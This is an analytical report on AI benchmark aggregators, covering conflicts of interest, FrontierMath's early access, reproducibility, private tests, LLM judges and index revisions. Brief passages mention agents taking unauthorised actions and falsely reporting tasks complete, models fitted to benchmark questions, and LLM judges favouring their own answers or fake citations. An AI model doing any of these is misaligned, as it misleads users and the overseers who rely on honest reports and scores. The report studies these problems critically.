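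This is a sound argument about incentives, but it doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to them. OpenAI is also a developer, and under this argument much of the blame falls on the people who write the tests. Companies can still penalise wrong answers in their own training. Developers of the leading models in autumn 2026 faced the same public benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates ranged from 4% to 59%, so the developers' own choices must matter a great deal.

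### When a ranking draws effort to a neglected fault

Optimising for a measure can help users if the measure captures a fault that developers had neglected. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% when it came out in November 2025, two days after the AA-Omniscience test. Artificial Analysis then added the test to its main index. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed in February 2026 with a rate of about 50%. If accuracy stayed the same, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 41% to about 23%.

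The fall was worth about 2.4 points on the index as it then stood ($38 \times 0.0625$), enough to change the order of models with close scores. The timing fits the idea that publishing the rate led Google to work on it. But Google may have started earlier, since Kalai and colleagues had drawn attention to the problem in September 2025, and customers complain about false answers with or without rankings.

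A flawed measure can also push developers in the wrong direction until someone fixes it. Arena's ranking of AI agents used to include a "steerability" score for how well a model corrected a mistake after a user pointed it out. Models that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and a model that got things right the first time got no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026. The next month it launched an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions to track unauthorised actions, false attribution and misleading reports that a task is complete. Competition to reduce these behaviours could be useful if the index detects them accurately.

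It is still unclear whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement carries over to other work. Jackson and colleagues have published some of the AA-Omniscience questions, so one check could be to compare the model's hallucination rates on the published and unpublished questions. A much lower rate on the published questions would suggest that the developer had fitted the model to them.

Asking the same questions without the instruction to abstain when unsure would be a more revealing check, since most people don't include such an instruction in their prompts. If Gemini 3.1 Pro then went back to guessing as often as its predecessor, it would have learned to follow the test's instructions, and ordinary users would see little benefit.

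Tests of other kinds of work would also help. In Artificial Analysis's Harvey LAB-AA, agents produce legal documents for 120 tasks and get zero for any task with a material hallucination. If the newer Gemini also beat the older one there by more than its general improvement would explain, the case for a real change would be much stronger.

A single model could still improve on its predecessor in both tests by coincidence. The best evidence would come from comparing many pairs of successive models, to see whether those whose hallucination rates fell most on AA-Omniscience also improved most elsewhere. The comparison should include models whose rates rose, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate was nine points above its predecessor's. No one seems to have published such a study.

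## Who pays the aggregators, and does it bias them?

Some of the developers ranked on Arena's leaderboard are also its customers. In September 2025 the company began selling evaluations. Buyers get a detailed analysis of how Arena's visitors judged their models, samples of the underlying feedback and a guaranteed delivery time (LMArena, *AI Evaluations*). By January 2026 the customers included OpenAI, Google and xAI (LMArena, 2026). The Information also named Microsoft.

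Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $30 million in December 2025 and had reached $100 million by June, or about $8 million a month. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so this income isn't recurring. If a few large developers account for most of it, they could cut it sharply within months.

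Investors have put in much more than that. Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a $1.7 billion valuation, partly to pay for the computing power its evaluations need. It raised another $200 million in October at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Artificial Analysis is a smaller business, with just over 20 staff at the start of 2026. Its founders explained how it makes money in *Artificial Analysis* (2026), an interview on the Latent Space podcast. Large firms subscribe to its reports on questions such as whether to lease chips or pay per use for a model. It also runs private benchmarks, some for companies that build AI. Co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said, "No one pays to be on the website."

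Vals AI raised $40 million in August 2026 at a $400 million valuation and said its revenue had grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results in the documents that accompany their models. It is unclear how much of its revenue comes from developers.

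These arrangements can create four conflicts of interest. A developer may pay the aggregator that ranks it. The same investors may hold stakes in both companies. A ranked company, or one of its suppliers, may provide the tests. And a sponsor may see the questions before its rivals do.

### When developers are customers

Aggregators are more likely to make defensible choices that happen to suit their customers than to sell first place outright. If they sold it, nobody would believe their evaluations, and developers would stop paying for them.

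The weights in a composite index are one such choice. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was about two points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience twice the weight of not hallucinating (10% against 5%). If Artificial Analysis had set these two weights the other way round, Carbon would have gained at least

$$(89-41)\times 0.05 = 2.4 \text{ points}$$

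on Astra, because 89 and 41 are their non-hallucination scores and Astra was also the more accurate of the two. That would probably have swapped their places. Nothing suggests that money influenced these weights, but a reader couldn't tell from the weights alone.

An aggregator's paid service can also change its ranking without any favouritism. Arena sells developers information about what its voters like and dislike. A developer that uses this information well will probably rise on Arena's leaderboard, even if Arena counts every vote fairly. Arena's pricing is also usage-based, so if it charges for testing unreleased models, it has a financial incentive to reject its auditors' recommendation of a strict limit on how many variants a developer may test.

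### When investors own both

Several of the venture firms behind Arena and Vals AI have also invested in developers:

| Investor | Aggregator | Some of the developers it has also backed |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Arena, Vals AI | OpenAI, xAI, Mistral |
| Lightspeed | Arena | Anthropic, Mistral |
| Khosla Ventures | Arena | OpenAI |
| Salesforce Ventures | Arena | Anthropic, Cohere |
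| Sequoia Capital | Vals AI | OpenAI, xAI |

Sequoia acquired its stake in Vals AI in a $5 million round in April 2024, according to *Vals AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

Some of the individual backers that Artificial Analysis lists have close ties to AI developers. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross joined Meta's AI division in 2025, and Adam D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018. Another backer, Shawn Wang, is the Latent Space host who interviewed the founders, so they gave their account of how they stay independent to one of their own backers.

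A stake in a developer can be worth far more than a stake in an aggregator. Suppose a fund owns a $310 million stake in Arena (10% of the company) and a $5 billion stake in a developer (1% of a company valued at $500 billion). If the developer's value rose 1%, the fund would gain $50 million, enough to offset the loss of about a sixth of its Arena stake.

That calculation suggests why an investor might want to influence a ranking, but minority investors don't normally decide how a company counts votes. Many of these funds also own stakes in several rival developers, so helping one could hurt another. There is no public evidence that an investor has interfered with a ranking.

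### When partners supply the tests

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index, which compares how well models find and fix security flaws in software. It also announced the Cyber Index Alliance, a group of companies that help design the index. The launch partners were IBM, Nvidia, the cloud company Vercel and the startup Collinear AI.

Collinear AI contributed a private benchmark of 120 tasks, in which a model checks a real open-source project for a flaw and then repairs it. Vercel contributed a private benchmark for finding flaws in application code. A third benchmark, with 131 tasks, came from a research centre at UC Berkeley. IBM and Nvidia advised on scope and methods but supplied no test questions.

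IBM and Nvidia both build AI models, and Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers. Advice on scope can affect who does well. For example, an adviser whose models are good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them would benefit if repairs counted for more. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, backs Artificial Analysis.

Keeping a benchmark private does not protect against its contributor, who has already seen the questions. A contributor can also bias the benchmark by accident. Vercel's benchmark compares each model's findings with a list of flaws that experts have confirmed. If those experts had started from one model's output, that model would have an advantage, and a rival that found a real flaw missing from the list might get no credit for it.

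Aggregators have good reason to accept this help, because companies that deal with security flaws every day know which ones matter, and few aggregators could write tests for them alone. Artificial Analysis names each partner and its role, so a buyer can look at each benchmark's results separately. If a model does well on both the contributed tests and the university's, the source of the tests is less of a worry.

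Vals AI has a similar arrangement. It developed its RSI Index, a benchmark for frontier risks, with CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI and other developers.

### FrontierMath and early access

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.

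The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but received permission only before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. It then thanked OpenAI in a footnote to the paper's fifth update, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In its marketing, OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% for o3, compared with 2.0% for the previous best model.

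More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder reported that a post on the forum LessWrong alleged they still didn't know about OpenAI's role after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI admitted that many hadn't known, and that its contract would have let it tell them an AI company was the sponsor.

In January 2025 Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had access to the FrontierMath problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any developer's models, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

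None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, by finding out which kinds of problem its models fail or by choosing the version and settings that score best. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The gap between that score and OpenAI's December result doesn't show that early access helped, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and the set of problems had also changed.

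The 50 withheld solutions allow a better check. If a model does much worse on those 50 problems than on the other 250, and the two sets are equally hard, it has probably benefited from seeing the solutions. For a model that solves a fraction $p$ of the problems, chance alone gives the difference between the two sets a standard error of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{250}\right)}$$

At $p = 0.25$ this is 6.7 percentage points, so only a gap of about 13 points or more would be convincing. The check could catch a model that had memorised many solutions, but it would easily miss a five-point advantage.

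Epoch AI afterwards promised to tell contributors about industry funding before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship and access publicly from the start. Its *What is Epoch* admits that OpenAI's special access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". For future benchmarks, Epoch AI plans to keep ownership and give developers equal access, either by publishing the questions or by selling controlled access to any company. Equal access would remove the sponsor's advantage, but charging for it would turn more of the ranked companies into customers.

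The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of the problems, which it corrected or removed. These errors could provide another check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised a wrong solution would be more likely to repeat the mistake than one that solved the problem itself. No one seems to have published that comparison.

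### What the defences protect against

Aggregators' main defence is that their business depends on their reputation. Arena presents its independence from developers as its main advantage over competitors, according to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview with Arena's chief executive. Sacra similarly argues that the paid service would lose value if developers thought they could buy a better rank.

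An aggregator's need to protect its reputation is a strong defence against obvious favours to customers or to companies that share an investor, but a weaker one against small favours, because its reputation suffers only if somebody notices. On Arena, a bias of a few points could decide first place and would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Another defence is to use the same public method for every model, which LMArena promised to do "regardless of any commercial interest". Arena also stated in its April 2026 policy that it can't stop testing a public model once it has begun, and that it will release the score whatever the result. Under this policy, a customer can't pay to hide a bad score for a model it has already released. Uniform rules protect against favours to one paying developer, but the rules themselves can still suit some developers better than others.

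Artificial Analysis has a third defence, which it calls its mystery shopper policy. Developers sometimes give it private access to a model before release, and could connect it to a better model than the one they sell. To guard against this, its staff open accounts that don't use its web domain and repeat the tests anonymously. It tells developers about the policy in advance. Hill-Smith said none had objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat.

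The anonymous accounts protect Artificial Analysis from being fooled by a developer. They don't directly address any of the four conflicts, since an aggregator could favour a customer using genuine scores. They also can't reveal very small differences in scores. Artificial Analysis aims for a margin of error of one point either way on its index, so two runs of the same model could differ by about 1.4 points without any manipulation.

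For contributed tests and early access, the better protections are to name the contributor or sponsor, include tests from other sources, and keep some solutions secret from everyone outside the aggregator.

### What happened with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have had a similar conflict of interest for half a century, because the borrower, called the issuer, pays for the rating of its own bonds. Moody's and S&P once charged investors instead, and they switched at different times, which gave economists a natural experiment.

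*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, while S&P started in 1974. Before then, Moody's gave higher ratings on average. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was mainly in bonds likely to bring in larger fees or with lower credit quality.

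Moody's ratings of the same bonds make it unlikely that S&P was just responding to an improvement in issuers' finances. But the higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, because S&P might have been too strict when investors paid.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, studied bonds backed by mortgages and other loans. After adjusting for each deal's risk and for lasting differences between issuers, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The effect was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom before the 2008 financial crisis. These agencies' situation resembles Arena's more closely, since a few large developers can buy many evaluations.

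In an earlier study, *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2003) examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P and the prices of the issuers' bonds. If agencies were protecting good customers, they would delay downgrading them, and investors would have marked down those customers' bonds before the downgrade. Covitz and Harrison did not find this pattern, and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations.

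These results don't necessarily conflict. Covitz and Harrison looked at how promptly agencies downgraded existing bonds, while the other two studies looked at the level of ratings. Covitz and Harrison's data also predate the worst of the boom in complex deals. Reputation probably works best when a product is simple and investors can quickly see a mistake. But the 1970s bonds were also fairly simple, so complexity can't be the whole explanation.

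### Where the comparison fails

Rating agencies rely on analysts' judgement, while most AI rankings apply a formula to scores or votes, which leaves an aggregator less room to favour a particular customer. If favours depend on discretion, as the results for complex deals suggest, the choice of benchmarks and weights deserves more suspicion than the scores themselves.

A credit rating agency can give every customer a better rating, but Arena can't move one developer up without moving another down. OpenAI, Google and xAI all pay Arena, and each would object if it favoured one of the others. Their objections wouldn't protect a university laboratory that buys nothing, so any bias is more likely to favour customers as a group over everyone else.

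Bias is also harder to punish in AI rankings than in credit ratings. When a highly rated bond defaults, investors can see that the rating was wrong, but no single event shows that a model should have ranked fourth instead of second. However, it is easier for buyers to avoid relying on a biased AI ranking, because they can try two models in an afternoon, while a bond investor may wait years to find out whether a borrower will repay.

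### Has payment changed an AI ranking?

No study seems to have shown that payment changed a model's place in an AI ranking. Singh and colleagues audited Arena and found that large developers had advantages over small ones, but their data end in April 2025, five months before Arena launched its paid service. Their findings show that an aggregator can treat developers unequally without selling them anything.

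Some weak evidence also counts against a simple link between payment and rank. Neither LMArena nor The Information named Anthropic as a customer in January 2026, yet Anthropic's models led Arena's text leaderboard when the betting sites checked it at the end of February, June and August. Anthropic may have been an unnamed customer in January or become a customer later.

A better test could copy the study of S&P. For each model, researchers could calculate $G$, the difference between its Arena score and the score that its results on fixed benchmarks would predict. They would then compare how the average $G$ changed for developers that became customers with how it changed for those that didn't:

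$$(\bar G_{\text{customers, after}}-\bar G_{\text{customers, before}})-(\bar G_{\text{others, after}}-\bar G_{\text{others, before}})$$

If customers' models rose further on Arena than their other scores could explain, that still wouldn't prove favouritism, because customers also buy information about what Arena's voters want and could have used it to tune their models. Researchers could check this by looking at models that customers had finished before they started paying. Those models couldn't have benefited from the information, so if their scores rose too, favouritism would be a more likely explanation. Researchers would need to know who Arena's customers are and when each began paying.

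## Can outsiders check how a ranking was made?

An aggregator could hardly hide a favour worth two or three points if anyone could rebuild its scores. To rebuild them, an outsider would need the questions, the prompts, the model's settings, the grading code, the raw answers, the weights and the margins of error. Raw answers are especially useful because a sceptic can regrade them cheaply, even after the developer has withdrawn the model.

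### What the three organisations publish

| | Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Arena, text leaderboard | Epoch AI, tests it runs itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Public for 40% of the weight, plus samples of some private tests | Visitors write them; Arena has released some | Public for most tests, but only 10 from FrontierMath |
| Prompts | Templates for many tests | Same as the questions | In the published code |
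| Settings | Effort level, tools, repeats | Model name and version | Temperature, system prompt, repeats |
| Grading | Scoring rules and some grader instructions | Visitors' votes | Code and the grade for each answer |
| Raw answers | Example tasks | Some released battles | Full logs for most tests |
| Weights | Published percentages | Public ranking code | Separate score for each test |
| Margin of error | Aims for one point either way on the total | Published for each score | One standard error either way |

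Epoch AI is the most open of the three about its own tests. It publishes code that is "extremely close" to what it ran, and its logs show every exchange with a model and how the software graded it. Visitors must pass a check that keeps out bots, so that the answers don't end up in training data.

Outsiders can use the logs to explain results that look absurd. One older model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, a science test on which random guessing would score 25%. The model often failed to put its answer in the required format, and the software gave those replies no credit.

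The Epoch Capabilities Index is harder to check than the tests Epoch AI runs. Anyone can download the scores and repeat the calculation with the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). But this checks only the arithmetic, not the scores themselves, and Epoch AI takes the scores for 14 of the benchmarks, including MMLU, from developers' own reports.

Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and many of its prompts. Its *AI Model Evaluations* also links to Stirrup, the open-source software that runs many of its agent tests. But an outsider who adds up the published results may not get the official total. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, found that the company freezes the AA-Briefcase rating it uses in a model's total, while the rating on the model's page can keep changing. Some totals are also estimates used until the company has tested the model.

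Outsiders can rerun Arena's ranking code on the votes it has released, but they can't reproduce the votes, because a new group of visitors would ask different questions and might have different tastes.

### What a rerun can establish

In 2025, Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores that eight developers had reported with the results of its own tests, using the best model it had tested from each developer.

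| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. A result above about 2 in either direction would have been statistically significant, but none exceeded 1. Even the difference for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick figure was not significant, although Meta had used a special version of that model on Arena. Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

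However, the test could easily have missed small exaggerations. Epoch AI ran most models 16 times on the 198 questions, for a total of 3,168 answers per model. With that many answers, luck in individual answers would produce a standard error of at most 0.9 points, but the reported errors were between 2 and 3.2. Most of that error must reflect how the score might have changed with a different set of questions. The developers used the same questions as Epoch AI, so this part shouldn't count when comparing their scores. With it included, seven of the eight developers' scores could have been three points higher and still passed. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick's, which was already 2.8 points above Epoch AI's.

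The differences also show a faint pattern. Mistral hadn't reported a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that companies did report, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would be above about 6% of the time.

Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was outside this comparison, showed a much larger gap. Anthropic reported 65% on the same test, while Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI thinks different settings caused the gap, but says the exact cause is hard to find because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

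A rerun can show that a reported score is roughly repeatable, but not that the score measures what readers think it measures. GPQA's questions are public, so a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well in the original test and the rerun.

### The price of secret questions

Private test sets address memorisation, and Artificial Analysis has quickly come to rely on them. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the private sets' share of its Intelligence Index to 40% on 4 September, partly to stop developers gaming the tests. The share rose to 45% days later in version 4.3, and to 60% in late October in version 5.

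Benchmark questions do sometimes end up in training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap between training data and some question-answering benchmarks. It also cites a test in which GPT-4 filled in hidden answers from MMLU 57% of the time, far more often than expected by chance.

But secrecy also stops outsiders from repeating the test or finding its mistakes. For example, Epoch AI eventually found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems were nearly all hidden from outsiders. Wohnig and colleagues argue that a private benchmark gives its owner sole authority over what counts as a good result. If only the answers are secret, outsiders can at least judge whether the questions make sense.

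Secret questions are not completely safe from developers either. To test a closed model, an aggregator normally has to send the questions to servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The developer doesn't get the answer key, but it could keep the questions and have experts answer them.

Publishing a sample of the test questions is a partial remedy. Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 of the original 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions. For version 1.1, it removed the public questions from the private test and chose a new public sample intended to give similar results. Across 86 models, it found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the two sets and an average difference of 0.2 points.

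An outsider can therefore run a model on the public sample and see whether the official score is plausible. The check is too coarse to settle close rankings, though. If net scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 still leaves a typical discrepancy of

$$25\sqrt{1-0.991^2}\approx 3.3 \text{ points.}$$

Artificial Analysis also chose the public sample to match the private questions, so the close agreement at launch is partly a result of that choice. Models released later will provide a better test. If one does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public sample.

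### A simulated market with private tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, by Dave, Truong and colleagues, uses a computer simulation to explore whether private tests would also make scores a better guide to what users want. The simulation has six developers, 51 consumer segments and 40 monthly rounds, during which 13 benchmarks come into use. Developers decide how to spend their budgets, and consumers choose between their models. In some runs, language models made the decisions for developers, funders and a regulator, while in others fixed rules did.

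Each simulated developer's model has a level $c_k$ in six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. Leaving out random noise, its score on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_b=\sum_k w_{b,k}\,c_k$$

where $w_{b,k}$ is how much the benchmark rewards ability $k$. Users' satisfaction comes from the same abilities, weighted by what those users need. The gap between the two shows how far a benchmark promises more or less than users get.

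In the runs with language models, when all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap narrowed on 10 and widened on the three that tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, it narrowed on nine.

The reason lies in how the simulation represents a private test. It gives the private version slightly different weights from the public one, so the score changes by

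$$\Delta s_b=\sum_k\left(w^{\text{private}}_{b,k}-w^{\text{public}}_{b,k}\right)c_k$$

even if the model stays the same. Take an invented model with 0.7 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge. A public clinical test that gives knowledge 65% of the weight and reasoning 35% would score it 0.57. If the private version weights them equally, the score rises to 0.60, but patients and doctors get exactly the same model. If the test already promised too much, the gap widens. On a test that mostly rewards reasoning, the same change would lower the score.

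Real models could have this kind of imbalance, because developers tend to invest in what popular benchmarks reward. The simulated developers invested more in reasoning than in knowledge. But when Dave and colleagues kept the private weights identical to the public ones, the stable pattern disappeared. The result depends on private tests rewarding different abilities from public ones. The two versions of AA-Omniscience probably reward almost the same abilities, since their correlation is 0.991.

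The results also depended on other choices the researchers made. When the opening benchmarks included a specialist knowledge test, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules. Four of the 13 results changed direction when the researchers counted only consumers who cared most about safety. The researchers also set the private weights and users' needs.

For these reasons Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a "hypothesis generator" and make no prediction about any real market. It gives researchers a reason to check whether the private part of a benchmark rewards different abilities from the public part. An aggregator could do this with results it already has.

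### When a language model does the grading

Even when a benchmark's questions are public, its scores can depend on a grader that outsiders can't easily inspect. Language models grade all or part of the benchmarks that make up at least 45% of the Intelligence Index. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the three different models that had graded three tests with a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, because it agreed well with human graders.

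Most totals barely moved, but the three tests made up only 30% of the index, so their own scores could have moved by three times as much. The largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. If the new grader caused all of it, that model's average score on the three tests rose by nine points. Artificial Analysis also updated a banking test in the same release, so readers can't tell from the totals alone how much the grader contributed.

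An LLM judge may also favour certain models. Pardasani and Singh cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers and those of related models higher. They also cite evidence that judges score answers higher when they contain fake citations.

Their own experiment tested whether judges' scores change when the model that wrote an answer is named. Seven models graded three models' answers to 58 questions, first without the writer's name and then with it. No model graded its own answers. On factual questions, the name made little difference overall. On political questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B about 1.6 points higher when the name was shown, but that result comes from only nine questions.

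With so many pairs of judge and author, some differences will look significant by chance. Three of the 36 comparisons in the two main sets of results passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about two. The paper's formula also subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, so a positive result should mean the name lowered the score, but Pardasani and Singh describe positive results as increases. Their pilot is a reason to hide names from judges, but it is poor evidence of how large the bias is.

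Hiding model names from the AI judges that grade answers is easy, and some aggregators already do it. A judge could still favour a style like its own without recognising which model wrote the answer. Artificial Analysis introduced a rotating panel of judges for one of its office-work tests in June, which should reduce the influence of any single model's preferences. If aggregators published the raw answers, outsiders could grade them with a different judge and see whether the ranking changed.

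### When the test changes

VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis replaced several easy tests in January 2026, the best scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. Readers can easily notice a drop that large, but smaller revisions can mislead them more because the new scores look comparable with the old ones.

The June revision allows a fairly clean before-and-after comparison. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* preserves the scores from 7 June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published new scores for the same models nine days later, giving more weight to agent tasks.

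| Model | 7 June | 16 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | about −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | about −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | about −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | about −11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | about −8 |

Gemini went from 4 points behind Opus to 10 behind, although neither model was new.

When a ranking changes its tests, a model can also fall further behind because a stronger rival has been released, so the two effects need separating. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports that the open-weight model scored 54 in April, 3 points behind the leaders. By 7 June the newer Opus 4.8 had reached 61.4 on the old tests, which put Kimi about 7 points behind. On the new tests Kimi scored 43 and Opus 56, a gap of 13. The gap therefore grew by 10 points, roughly four from the better rival and six from the change of tests.

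Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within days in September. GPT-6 Astra had launched five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and was still behind it in version 4.2. Version 4.3 replaced two tests, and both models scored 53. Astra's seven-point lead on one of the new tests, a harder version of Terminal-Bench, was worth 0.7 points in the index. By 9 September, the summary of Astra's results from Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it in joint first place. A buyer who read about Astra in the first week of September would have got a different impression of the same model from one who read about it a week later.

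Artificial Analysis says it had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches, then made them because models were improving so fast. The reason is sensible, but launches are now so frequent that almost any revision will help some company's new model.

The move to version 5 in October widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis doesn't say which models it compared to get the three-point figure, so outsiders can't divide this change as neatly as they can Kimi K2.6's.

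Part of the gap's growth is certainly due to the tests. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, and for GPT-6.1 Sol it doubled from 10 to 20. These models hadn't changed, so the new index spreads scores out more. But doubling a 3-point gap would make it only 6 points, so the new tests must also have been especially hard for open models, or the models being compared must have changed.

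The individual results point to the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index with 58, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Opus was 25 points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science and at least 18 ahead on FrontierCode 2.0. Both tests were new to the index and had a weight of 15%, so together they account for at least

$$(25+18)\times 0.15 = 6.45 \text{ points}$$

of the 12. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index, Kimi had the highest score of any model. Someone who wants an agent for that kind of work could reasonably ignore the wider gap.

 

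The gap also depends on which models count as open. Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's weights. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which made the gap 26 points on the same day.

Revisions can also prevent comparisons with older models. On 2 November, 87 models in Raschka's gallery had a page on Artificial Analysis's site, but only 15 had a version 5 total. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, stopped using the index that month because version 5 covered only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023.

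Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for comparing models released years apart. Like Epoch AI's index, it puts them on one scale by estimating ability from overlapping sets of tests. But Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as results arrive, which can move old scores by a few points, and it says it may revisit the two models that anchor the scale. The simplest safeguard is to publish each model's old and new scores side by side at every revision.

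### Supervised exams and sealed records

Some researchers want stronger guarantees than an aggregator's assurances. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, which has a working prototype and would run benchmarks like supervised exams. Under the proposal, contributors write secret questions, and every model answers them in the same sealed computing environment, which keeps signed logs. After each round, the organisers retire some questions and may publish them for others to inspect.

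Before the exam, contributors also publish a hash of the questions and answers. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. When the questions come out later, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody altered the answer key after seeing the results.

PeerBench would solve much of the conflict between secrecy and checking by keeping questions secret while they are in use and publishing them afterwards. Its weak point is the sealed environment, because developers of closed models would have to hand over their most valuable files or run the models on their own servers, where the organisers can't supervise them. PeerBench would also depend on reviewers to judge whether the questions were good, since a hash can't show that.

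Pardasani and Singh propose a narrower system for LLM judges. A judge grades an answer without knowing its author, then records a hash of the score and a secret random number on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. It learns the author's name only after that. It then reveals the score and the random number, and the software checks them against the hash. There are few possible scores, so without the random number anyone could hash them all and find the one that matches.

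The record proves that the judge didn't change its score after the name was revealed, but whoever runs the test could have put the name in the judge's prompt beforehand. Outsiders would still have to trust the judge's software. An aggregator could get most of the same benefit by posting the hashes on an ordinary public website.

Neither system shows that the tested model is the one customers get. Pardasani and Singh mention zkLLM, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove which model produced an answer without revealing its weights. Artificial Analysis tries to address the same problem through anonymous purchases, which costs less but produces no proof that an outsider can check.

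Aggregators could adopt the most useful part of these proposals with existing technology. They could post a hash of each private test when they add it to an index, then publish the questions, raw answers and grades when they retire the test. Outsiders could check the ranking only months later, after buyers had acted on it, but knowing that the check was coming would give aggregators good reason to be careful.

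## What part could aggregators play in regulation and procurement?

An inaccurate ranking today mostly harms people who chose to trust it. If a government wrote rankings into its rules or contracts, they would also affect companies and citizens who had no choice. A government's use of a ranking determines how accurate and independent it must be.

| Role | Accuracy it requires | Independence it requires |
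|---|---|---|
| Informing the public | Clear definitions, settings and margins of error | Open disclosure of customers and investors |
| Guiding government purchases | Tests close to the contract's work, on the exact version and settings the agency will get | No significant income from the bidders |
| Supplying evidence to regulators | Raw answers and methods that officials can check | Full disclosure to the regulator, and other sources to compare |
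| Triggering legal duties | Very small errors near the threshold, stable tests and a right of appeal | No financial tie to any company the duty could affect |

The requirements get stricter down the table because fewer people can stop a mistake. A reader can ignore a doubtful score and a regulator can ask for more evidence, but a legal trigger takes effect automatically.

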